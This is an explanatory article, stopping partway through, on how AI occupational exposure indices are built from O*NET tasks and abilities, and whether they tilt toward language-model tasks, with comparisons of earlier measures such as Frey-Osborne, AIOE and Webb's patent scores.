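# Are AI Occupational Exposure Indices Biased Toward Language-Model Tasks?

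## What is an exposure index, and what would make it biased?

An occupational exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work a technology, usually some form of artificial intelligence, could do or substantially speed up. Researchers published such indices years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best-known recent ones measure exposure to language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and they give office work high scores and physical work low scores.

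Older indices often pointed the other way. Frey and Osborne (2017) had machine-learning experts judge which jobs computers could take over, and their scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so lower-paid jobs tend to look more at risk. For the Eloundou scores, the 2023 task ratings from the paper "GPTs are GPTs", the correlation is +0.42. Both figures come from *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the International Labour Organization. Jobs changed little between 2017 and 2023, but the technology that raters had in mind changed a great deal. The newer pattern might be a fact about AI or a result of choices the indices' builders made, and telling which requires knowing how the scores are produced.

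### From a job to a number

Most index builders start from O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors and updates every quarter. Version 31.0 has 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of what workers in an occupation do. For pharmacy technicians, the public site O*NET OnLine lists 21 tasks, including entering prescriptions into a computer, filling bottles and operating the cash register. Other parts of the database cover the abilities a job requires (such as near vision and finger dexterity for a pharmacy technician), its general work activities, and its working conditions. For example, 74% of the pharmacy technicians who answered the survey stand continually or almost continually.

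A builder takes either the tasks or the abilities and asks a rater to score each one for a given technology. The rater may be a panel of experts, a crowd of paid survey respondents or, increasingly, a language model. The Eloundou raters, for instance, judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at equal quality. The builder then adds the scores up with weights:

$$E_o = \sum_{t} w_{o,t}\, s_{o,t}, \qquad \sum_{t} w_{o,t} = 1$$

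Here $E_o$ is the exposure of occupation $o$, $s_{o,t}$ is the score of task $t$ in that occupation, and $w_{o,t}$ is the task's weight. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights each task by its estimated share of working time. AIOE (AI Occupational Exposure), the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, uses much the same sum but scores abilities instead of tasks and weights each ability by how much the job needs it.

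As an example with invented numbers, suppose a pharmacy technician's day has five tasks, and a rater scores each one for a language model: 1 if the model could substantially speed up the task by itself, 0.5 if it would need added software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Share of time | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters prescriptions and insurance claims | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
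| Counts and packs tablets | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Answers customers | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Restocks shelves | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Checks pills by eye | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.45. If the builder has no time shares and weights the five tasks equally, the score is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.40. The gap is small because time weights add 0.10 for prescription entry but subtract 0.05 for the pill check.

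Only the first row of the table is a text task, meaning one whose inputs and outputs are mostly text or code and which a person can do entirely at a computer. Answering customers also uses language, but it happens aloud and across a counter. An architecture here means a family of AI systems with a particular kind of input and output: language models, image recognition, robot control, or prediction from structured data. The pill check has an image as its input, and tablet counting has hand movements as its output, so a machine that did either would belong to a different architecture from language models.

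Machine-learning researchers normally use "architecture" to mean the design of the neural network, and in that sense the families of AI systems overlap. The transformer, the design used in language models, is also used in many image recognisers and robot controllers. But a transformer needs a camera to check a pill and a gripper to fill a pharmacy bottle, so an exposure index has to be based on what the whole system can sense and do.

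### Exposure, adoption and displacement

The 0.45 measures only exposure. Adoption is the actual use of a technology at work, and displacement is the loss of work, jobs or pay because a technology took over tasks. A pharmacy chain may leave all prescription entry to its technicians because its insurers reject automated claims, which is exposure without adoption. Another chain may buy the software and have its technicians spend the saved time at the counter, which is adoption without displacement. According to the ILO brief, productivity gains can also lower costs and expand demand, and in the past this has contributed to net job growth even as machines took over tasks.

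The people who use the indices mostly know this and use them to decide where to look. In *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, a Reserve Bank of Australia staff note, Major (2026) sorts Australian occupations by exposure and compares how each group has fared since November 2022. Major calls the scores a screening tool and warns that they don't capture actual adoption or changes in firms' hiring or pay decisions. Banque de France's *Generative AI* similarly compares permanent hires of young workers across occupations, according to how easily generative AI could do or assist with each occupation's tasks.

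Staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) consulted exposure estimates when choosing which occupations to research for the ten-year employment projections, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. In August 2026, BLS also published its own index for people planning careers, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which merges five outside measures into four labels from "Low" to "Very high". BLS converts each measure into percentile ranks before combining them, so the labels only place an occupation relative to other occupations. A "High" label does not mean that AI could do a high share of the work.

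Mouchel and colleagues name the OECD, the ILO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum as relying on task-based exposure frameworks. The ILO brief lists their uses as forecasting automation risk, setting priorities for reskilling money and assessing inequality. These uses come close to predicting displacement, which an exposure score cannot do by itself. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traced the Eloundou scores through later policy work and found that this work often left out the limits stated in the original paper. Even a sound index can mislead without its limits stated. Bias is a separate problem, which can enter through the weights, the scores or the choice of technology.

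### Weighting bias

An index has weighting bias when its task list or weights give text tasks more than their share of working time. This mistake is easy to make with O*NET, which doesn't record how much time workers spend on each task. It rates tasks on importance, relevance and frequency, according to its *Task Ratings* documentation, and index builders have used all three as stand-ins for time. The Eloundou method counts each "core" task as 1 and each "supplemental" task as 0.5. A task is core if at least 67% of surveyed workers call it relevant and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5.

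An equal-weighted score also depends on how finely the task list divides the work. The paperwork in one row of the invented example corresponds to about five statements in the real O*NET entry: checking that prescriptions are complete, entering them, keeping patient profiles, computing charges, and preparing insurance claims. If the example listed these as five rows, each scored 1, and kept the other four rows unchanged, the equal-weighted score would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. The time-weighted score would stay at 0.45, because the technician's day would be the same. The real entry also splits physical work finely, so this does not prove that O*NET tilts toward text for pharmacy technicians. But a tilt can arise solely from how the list's writers divide up a job.

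Comparing an index's weights with a record of how workers spend their hours would show any weighting bias. No such record covers every occupation, but Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) approximated one in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They took task frequencies from O*NET, asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer each time a worker does it, and solved for the durations that would fit a seven-hour working day. For massage therapists, exposed tasks such as keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans make up 44% of tasks under the core-and-supplemental weights, but only 16% of working time on the new estimate.

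That is a clear case of weighting bias, though the 16% is partly a language model's judgment. The researchers checked the model's rankings against those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations and found broad agreement. But all five were office jobs (human-resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives), so the figure for massage therapists depends on the method also working for physical jobs. The correction can also raise a score. Actuaries go from 37% of tasks exposed to 89% of working time, because a few long analytical tasks fill most of their day.

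There is also evidence that the choice of weights hardly matters. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a replication of an older machine-learning index, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which importance weights and equal weights gave nearly identical occupation scores (correlation 0.986). This is much weaker evidence about weighting by time, because workers rate tasks as important for reasons that have little to do with how long they take. Barbers, for example, give high ratings to both cutting hair and sterilising instruments, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, but presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair.

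### Rating bias

Rating bias arises when the rater scores some kinds of task as more or less exposed than the technology's performance warrants. In the example, a rater who scores customer questions 1 instead of 0.5 raises the technician's exposure score from 0.45 to 0.55. The proper test is a timed trial in which people do several kinds of task with and without the technology, and the results are compared with the ratings. If the ratings are too high by the same amount for every kind of task, the index overstates exposure but is not biased toward text tasks. That bias arises only if the errors differ between text tasks and the rest.

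Disagreement among raters is easier to find but is weaker evidence of bias. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked language models to label tasks from the task description alone. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels. When the prompt included news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed.

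Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the Eloundou rubric and differed 3.6-fold in average exposure. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix cognitive and physical tasks. Pharmacy technician is one such mixed job, so any single rater's score for it deserves suspicion. But we can't determine from this spread which rater is right, or whether the raters share a bias toward text.

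A fair rating can also become biased as it gets older, and this may understate the exposure of text tasks. BLS notes that its three theoretical sources reflect AI as of mid-2023 at the latest. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a text task that a careful rater scored 0 or 0.5 in 2023 may well deserve a 1 now.

### Scope bias

Scope bias occurs when an index covers one AI architecture but people read it as exposure to AI in general. It can occur even if the weights and scores are correct. According to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), plumbers are near the bottom of several exposure rankings, and for a language-model index that is correct. A chatbot can help with a plumber's invoices and scheduling but cannot solder a joint. The score doesn't cover robots, so it would be a mistake for, say, a training ministry to conclude from it that AI will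 not affect plumbing.

Evidence for scope bias lies partly in the instructions given to raters and partly in how readers interpret the result. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Mouchel and colleagues, specifies an agent that can browse the web and use office software but has no physical sensors or actuators, so tasks dominated by physical work fall into the unexposed class. BLS states that most of its sources focus on language models and leave out image and video generation, and that a "Low" label does not make an occupation safe from future technological change. Yet the table is still headed "AI exposure", and many people will read only the label.

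Sometimes an index's scoring instructions treat one architecture as all of AI. *US Job Market Visualizer*, by the AI researcher Karpathy, is a public map of 342 US occupations, which he describes as a development tool and not a serious economic publication. The map's option is labelled "Digital AI Exposure", but the prompt behind it is for scoring each occupation's "overall AI Exposure" with a language model. The prompt treats physical presence and manual skill as natural barriers, and gives plumbers as an example of a 2 or 3 out of 10. Karpathy adds that a prompt about humanoid robots would colour the map differently.

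The invented pharmacy example has the same gap. Its 0 for counting and packing tablets is right for a language model, but one of the 21 tasks in the real O*NET entry is to supply and monitor robotic machines that dispense medicine into containers and label them. Whether or not those machines count as AI, a reader who took the 0 to mean that no machine could do the work would be wrong about pharmacies today. The practical harm from scope bias depends on whether other architectures would rank occupations in roughly the same order, which can only be tested with an index built for those architectures. A plumber who scores low on a language-model index could score either low or high on an index for robots.

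## How were the measures before ChatGPT built?

Researchers were scoring drivers, builders and warehouse workers for automation long before language models worked well. Between 2003 and 2021 they built at least six measures, several of which covered robots, driving or machine vision. The results depend on which technology the researchers considered, what they scored (a job trait, an ability, a task or a whole occupation) and who did the scoring. These choices largely explain why actuaries are near the top of one list and forklift drivers are at the top of another.

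### Routine work and explicit rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* why the spread of computers went together with rising demand for college graduates. In their view, computers carry out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. They therefore called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down.

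This gave them four kinds of task:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others |
| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, truck driving |

They expected computers to replace workers in the routine column, make diagnosticians and lawyers more productive, and have little effect on cleaners and truck drivers. This classification does not depend on whether a task involves text. It treats legal writing, which is almost entirely a text task, as safe from replacement and repetitive assembly as exposed to it.

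They had ordinary software and programmed machinery in mind. Their examples of nonroutine work included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque, because both need visual or motor processing that no one could reduce to rules. They knew that software that learns patterns, such as neural networks, was being developed, but it had played little part in the computer revolution they were studying. The measure therefore didn't cover systems that learn from examples, or the work such systems would later do.

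To turn the idea into numbers they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed jobs on 44 characteristics. The researchers picked five of these ratings as stand-ins:

- adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards, for routine cognitive tasks
- finger dexterity, for routine manual tasks
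- mathematical reasoning, for nonroutine analytic tasks
- directing, controlling and planning activities, for nonroutine interactive tasks
- eye-hand-foot coordination, for nonroutine manual tasks

The stand-ins are rough. Finger dexterity is a reasonable sign of assembly-line work, but dentists need it too, and their work varies from patient to patient. Autor and colleagues themselves pointed out that the dictionary undersampled service jobs, defined some measures imprecisely and left out important skills.

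The 2003 paper did not rank occupations on a single scale. That step came with Autor and Dorn, who studied the growth of low-paid service jobs in a paper that circulated from 2009 and appeared in a journal in 2013. Their index for occupation $k$ is

$$RTI_k = \ln R_k - \ln M_k - \ln A_k$$

where $R$ is the average of the two routine ratings, $M$ is the coordination rating and $A$ ("abstract") is the average of the mathematics and planning ratings. With invented ratings, a clerk with $R = 8$, $M = 1$ and $A = 2$ gets $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A bus driver with $R = 2$, $M = 8$ and $A = 1$ gets $\ln 0.25$, about −1.39.

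The formula subtracts coordination, so jobs that consist mainly of steering a vehicle score near the bottom, and bus drivers score lowest of all. A driverless bus would not change that score, because the formula has no term for machine vision. Butchers, secretaries, payroll clerks and bank tellers are at the other end. The exposed group includes both paperwork and handwork, which fits Autor and Dorn's description of routine work as clerical and production tasks.

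### Seventy labelled occupations and the 47% headline

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2013) considered newer technologies in *The Future of Employment*, including mobile robots, such as driverless cars, and systems that learn from large data sets. If a machine can learn a task from examples, nobody has to write down the rules, so the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer marks what computers can do. Frey and Osborne instead asked what would still stop a machine, and identified three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

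Frey and Osborne (2017) began their estimate with human judgments. In the journal version of *The Future of Employment*, they describe how they and a group of machine-learning researchers "subjectively hand-labelled 70 occupations", giving each a 1 if they thought a machine could do the job and a 0 if not. They drew on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department and on "eyeballing" the O*NET tasks. Reducing an occupation's tasks to a single digit can't have been easy. One firefighter's task list, reproduced in emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017), includes felling trees, finding one's way around a fire with map and compass, attending conferences and teaching the public about fire prevention.

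Next they described each occupation using nine O*NET variables tied to the bottlenecks. Three covered perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped, awkward positions), two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others).

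A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled cases, then connected the variables to the labels. It fits a smooth function $f$ over the nine variables, so that occupations with similar profiles get similar values, and converts the value into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable} \mid x_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x_k)}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the list of nine ratings for occupation $k$. Frey and Osborne used the fitted function to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability. As American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* sets out, they called anything under 30% low risk and anything over 70% high risk. The headline is the share of US employment in the high-risk group:

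$$S = \sum_k e_k \, \mathbf{1}[p_k > 0.7] \approx 47\%$$

where $e_k$ is the occupation's share of employment, $p_k$ is its probability, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of workers in occupations that score above a cutoff, whether the score is 0.71 or 0.99. It is neither the share of jobs they expected to disappear nor an average probability. The classifier can show that the labellers were consistent, in the sense that nine variables are enough to reproduce most of their labels, and it can extend those labels to jobs they never discussed. It can't show that the labels were right, because there was nothing else to check it against.

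Frey and Osborne's estimates show little sign of a tilt toward text tasks. The probability of automation was 99% for telemarketers and 89% for taxi drivers, but 3.8% for writers and 3.5% for lawyers. Frey and Osborne treated persuasion and originality as bottlenecks to automation, so jobs that consist of producing original or persuasive prose scored low.

The same trait can also raise a job's score on one measure and lower it on another. Finger dexterity raises the score on Autor and Dorn's index, because they take it as a sign of repetitive handwork that machines can copy. Frey and Osborne treat it as lowering the score, because robots are bad at delicate handwork. Pharmacists are among the ten most routine occupations on Autor and Dorn's index, but Frey and Osborne gave them a 1.2% chance of automation. Dexterity probably explains only part of this difference, since pharmacists also advise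 and care for people.

### From 47% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, reworked Frey and Osborne's estimate for the same technology, but objected to the assumption that a machine takes over a whole occupation or none of it. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and two people with the same job title may do quite different work. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of them work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

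Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers in the survey, estimated which tasks and characteristics went with a high probability, and used that relationship to estimate a probability for each worker in 21 countries. Using the same 70% threshold, they found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

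A hypothetical example shows why the drop is so steep. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a probability of 0.98. The occupation-level count puts all 100 above the threshold. If the workers are instead scored individually, and the 25 who work alone get 0.8 while the 75 who deal with clients get 0.5, only 25 are above the threshold, although the average probability is still 0.575. A count of workers above a threshold is very sensitive to how the scores are spread, and scoring workers instead of occupations moves many scores toward the middle.

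Arntz and colleagues were surely right that bookkeepers' work varies. But a statistical model's predictions nearly always vary less than the scores it was fitted to, so some of the fall from 47% to 9% would have happened even if every bookkeeper did the same things. Their model also used workers' education and income, neither of which measures whether a machine could do the work. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the 47% estimate was fragile than that the true figure is 9%.

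Scoring individuals also introduced a new gap. The survey asks in detail about reading, writing, numbers, computers and dealing with other people, but asks little about physical work beyond how often the job involves long physical effort or skilled use of the hands. Two plasterers whose workdays differ greatly may give nearly identical answers. The new estimate also inherited any mistakes about what machines can do from Frey and Osborne's labels, since its probabilities came from them.

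### Suitability for machine learning

The next measure was limited to one kind of AI, machine learning, but extended to every task in O*NET. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored 18,156 tasks for "suitability for machine learning". They credit most of the recent progress to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets. At the time, this mostly meant systems that learn to map an input to an output, such as a photograph to a label or a loan application to the chance of default.

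The rubric came from an earlier paper by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell. Under it, a task suits machine learning if its inputs and outputs are well defined, large digital data sets of examples exist, feedback on success is clear and some error is tolerable. A task is poorly suited if it needs long chains of reasoning, background knowledge, an explanation of the decision, or specialised dexterity or mobility. The full questionnaire scores each task on 23 criteria, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*.

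Scoring 18,156 tasks on 23 criteria would have been expensive, so the researchers had people rate "detailed work activities" instead. These are the more general activities under which O*NET groups its task statements, and many occupations share them. According to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people rated each of 2,059 activities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The raters came from an online crowdsourcing platform. Each task then took its score from the activities it belonged to, and each occupation's score was the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

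The shortcut saves money but ignores context. An activity such as "greet customers" would get the same score for a funeral director as for an event planner. The crowd workers also had to judge what machine learning could do, and most crowd workers have never trained a model. Occupation scores range only from about 2.8 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges, so small differences in how the workers read a question could move an occupation a long way in the ranking.

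Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that most occupations contain some tasks suitable for machine learning, that it could take over few occupations completely, and that it affects different occupations from earlier waves of automation. The ranking supports the last finding, because the top occupations are concierges, mechanical drafters and funeral directors, followed closely by credit authorisers and brokerage clerks, and these are neither mainly writing jobs nor mainly routine ones. Tasks that involve images or predictions from data fit the rubric as well as text tasks do. The rubric gives low scores to physical work and to text tasks that need a long argument, though language models can now do many of those text tasks.

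### AIOE, from AI applications to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, took AI apart before they took jobs apart. They began with ten applications from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit that tracked progress in AI, and chose those with measured progress since 2010:

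- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation, and answering questions about a picture
- reading comprehension, language modelling and translation
- speech recognition
- recognition of instrumental music tracks

Only the three applications on the third line use text alone. Language modelling is one of the ten applications and has the same weight as recognising a guitar part.

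On the other side of the link are the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs, from oral comprehension to static strength. Felten and colleagues asked gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk how the applications relate to the abilities. The answers fill a matrix of 520 cells, where $x_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$. Adding up the ten applications gives the exposure of the ability:

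$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to every application gets 5. The exposure of occupation $k$ is then a weighted average over abilities:

$$AIOE_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

$L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ the job requires, which O*NET rates on a seven-point scale, and $I_{jk}$ is its importance, rated from 1 to 5. Each is divided by its maximum so that the two count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has importance 4.5 and level 4.88, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has importance 1 and level 0, so its weight is zero.

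The denominator changes some scores considerably. Without it, surgeons rank third, 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, because they need a great many abilities at a high level. With it, they fall to 0.05 standard deviations below the mean, while physicists, who had scored almost the same as surgeons, stay 1.35 above. A surgeon may reason as much as a physicist does, but also needs steady hands and good eyes, and the weight on manual abilities lowers the surgeon's average. AIOE therefore measures how large a part the exposed abilities play in a job's mix of abilities. Felten and colleagues finally rescaled the scores of 774 occupations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a negative score means only that exposure is below average.

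The 2021 ranking put genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries at the top, with judges sixth and judicial law clerks tenth. Dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers were at the bottom. Although seven of the ten AI applications behind the ranking were not purely text-based, it already tilted toward office work and looked much like the later language-model rankings.

Felten and colleagues decided to isolate AI from robotics, machine vision and autonomous vehicles, on the grounds that AI is largely software. The separation is imperfect, since their own list of AI applications includes image recognition. But the decision partly determined a roofer's low score before anyone answered a survey question.

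Survey respondents related all ten applications, including video games and image recognition, most closely to cognitive and sensory abilities, so the ranking hardly changes when Felten and colleagues leave some applications out. The matrix also stayed much the same when they kept only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, which suggests that the pattern is more than a layperson's mistake. But respondents judged only whether an application and an ability are related, and nobody measured a machine's performance on either, so these results don't show that the pattern matches what AI can do. For example, a respondent may well associate chess with deductive reasoning, but that association is little evidence that a chess program could help a judge.

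Progress in machine vision did count, and it raised the scores even of accountants, who look at documents all day. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the weighted total for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th. The gap comes from the remaining 20%, of which sensory abilities such as sight and hearing make up 91% for accountants but 53% for the technicians, who need more physical and motor abilities. An inspector on a building site gets the same credit for good eyesight, but having to climb ladders lowers the score.

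Felten and colleagues also found that employers ask for AI skills more often in job adverts for occupations with high scores. This is only modest support for the scores, since an advert for AI skills may come from a firm that builds AI. The researchers state that the score does not distinguish between AI replacing people and helping them.

Because the matrix treats each AI application separately, anyone can recalculate exposure using only some of them. Felten, Raj and Seamans later found that telemarketers ranked as most exposed to language modelling alone, and interior designers to image generation alone. Robotics Occupational Exposure, a 2026 index, applies the same method to robot capabilities. Even after ChatGPT's release, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) chose the original index over newer measures for *AI and Jobs*, their study of American employment.

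### Patents matched to tasks

Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, scored exposure without human raters. His 2020 paper compares patents with the tasks workers do. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the text of 16,400 AI patents. He extracted pairs from O*NET's task statements in the same way, and grouped similar nouns so that a patent about one kind of animal could match a task about another.

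The score of an occupation depends on how often its own pairs turn up in the patents. If $f_c$ is the share of all the pairs in a set of patents that are pair $c$, then

$$\text{Exposure}_k = \frac{\sum_{t} w_{t} \sum_{c \in t} f_c}{\sum_{t} w_{t}\, n_t}$$

where $t$ runs over the tasks of occupation $k$, $w_t$ is the task's weight (from O*NET's frequency, importance and relevance ratings) and $n_t$ is the number of pairs in the task. If 50 out of every 10,000 pairs in the AI patents were "diagnose disease", a doctor's diagnostic task would pick up 0.005 for it.

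The formula isn't specific to AI, so Webb could apply it to any set of patents. He used it on AI, software and robot patents. The robot scores are highest for forklift drivers, crane operators and lift installers, and lowest for payroll clerks. The software scores are highest for broadcast equipment operators and water treatment plant operators. The AI scores are highest for clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists and power plant operators, who spend much of their time reading samples, images and instruments. College teachers and performers have AI scores near the bottom.

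Word matching avoids the guesswork of raters, but a patent shows only that someone thought an idea worth protecting, so a method that works badly counts as much as one that works well. Advances released as research papers or open code count only once someone patents a use for them. Webb also had to use judgment in choosing the keywords that decide whether a patent is about AI. Still, this measure handles scope best of all those before ChatGPT, because a reader interested in warehouse work can look up the robot column instead of guessing from the AI column.

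### The measures side by side

Economists at the time knew that the measures disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and colleagues, 2022) used three of them (an earlier version of the Felten index, suitability for machine learning, and Webb's AI score) because each is based on different assumptions about what AI can do.

The measures disagree most clearly about drivers. Bus and taxi drivers have the lowest scores for routine work, but taxi drivers have an 89% chance of automation in Frey and Osborne's list, and forklift drivers top Webb's robot ranking. The measures agree more about clerical work. Secretaries, telemarketers, credit authorisers and procurement clerks each score high on at least one measure from 2003 to 2021, though the measures cover very different technologies. A high score for clerks therefore isn't by itself evidence that an index was built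 around language models. The scores of lawyers, judges and writers are more informative, since Frey and Osborne considered lawyers and writers almost immune to automation, and AIOE put judges in its top ten eight years later.

The builders scored tasks or abilities and added up the scores, a method that worked just as well for looms, robots and image recognition. Each builder chose which technology to measure, and none set out to measure text.

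| Measure | Technology covered | Unit scored | Rater | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-task index, Autor and Dorn | Programmed computers and machinery | Job traits | Government job examiners | Butchers, secretaries | Bus drivers, taxi drivers |
| Probability of computerisation, Frey and Osborne | Machine learning and mobile robots, including driverless cars | Whole occupations | Machine-learning researchers for 70 occupations, a classifier for the rest | Telemarketers | Recreational therapists |
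| Worker-level re-estimate, Arntz and colleagues | Same as Frey and Osborne | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's scores, spread by a statistical model | No occupation ranking | No occupation ranking |
| Suitability for machine learning, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Deep learning on text, images and data | Work activities | Online crowd | Concierges, mechanical drafters | Massage therapists, animal scientists |
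| AIOE, Felten and colleagues | Ten applications: games, images, language, speech, music | Abilities | Online crowd | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Dancers, fitness trainers |
| Webb, AI score | Patented AI | Verb-object pairs in tasks | Text matching | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers | Animal caretakers, food preparation workers |
| Webb, software score | Patented software | Verb-object pairs in tasks | Text matching | Broadcast equipment operators, water treatment operators | Barbers, podiatrists |
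| Webb, robot score | Patented robots | Verb-object pairs in tasks | Text matching | Forklift drivers, crane operators | Payroll clerks, performers |

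## How do language-model measures score a task?

Earlier measures used abilities and patents, but after ChatGPT's release, index builders could ask raters directly about one product. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked whether a worker with a language model could do each task in O\*NET in half the time and equally well. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

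### The halved-time test

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, any equipment the task mentions, and the most powerful OpenAI language model. The model reads and writes text, handles about 2,000 words of input, and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then gets one of four labels:

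| Label | Rule | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, not exposed | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, directly exposed | The model alone can halve the time | Applying computing theory to new uses |
| E2, exposed with added software | The model alone cannot, but software built on it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
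| E3, exposed with image capability | The model could if it also viewed and created images | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters find it easy to apply, and set it fairly high because they expected real time savings to fall short of the estimates. If a model cuts the time a task takes by 40%, the task gets the same E0 label as one the model can't help with. E1 covers both tasks whose time the model halves and tasks it can finish alone, so the label doesn't show whether a task still needs a person.

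The rule for E2 is looser, because a rater only has to find it "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time a task takes. Negotiation gets an E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute. The rubric keeps this label despite its caveat that many people would have to accept this way of working.

Physical work gets an E0 almost by definition. The rubric gives the equipment repair an E0 because more than half of the task requires hands or some other body. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also get an E0. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, no tasks count as exposed on any of the paper's measures. As with tablet counting in the pharmacy example, an E0 doesn't show whether a robot could do the task. Occupations with high scores on Webb's robot-patent measure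 tend to have lower Eloundou scores, after controlling for the other older measures.

### Human raters and GPT-4

People rated O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and some of its tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and gave the rest to annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly did not know which job an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

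Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether the model alone could halve the time a task takes, which is labelled E1. But each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning labels at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22, and the published figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to about a third of the tasks that humans had labelled E1.

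People and GPT-4 agreed much better on the broader question of whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software. They agreed 82.1% of the time, against about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. So their ratings were similar for what language models might one day help with, but quite different for what the models could already do alone. Some of this agreement arose because the researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to the human labels. Later models also disagree with one another, which the next section covers.

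### Alpha, beta and gamma

Let $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of an occupation's tasks labelled E0, E1 and E2, with E3 counted as part of E2. Eloundou and colleagues built three summary scores from them:

$$\alpha = e_1, \qquad \beta = e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_2, \qquad \gamma = e_1 + e_2$$

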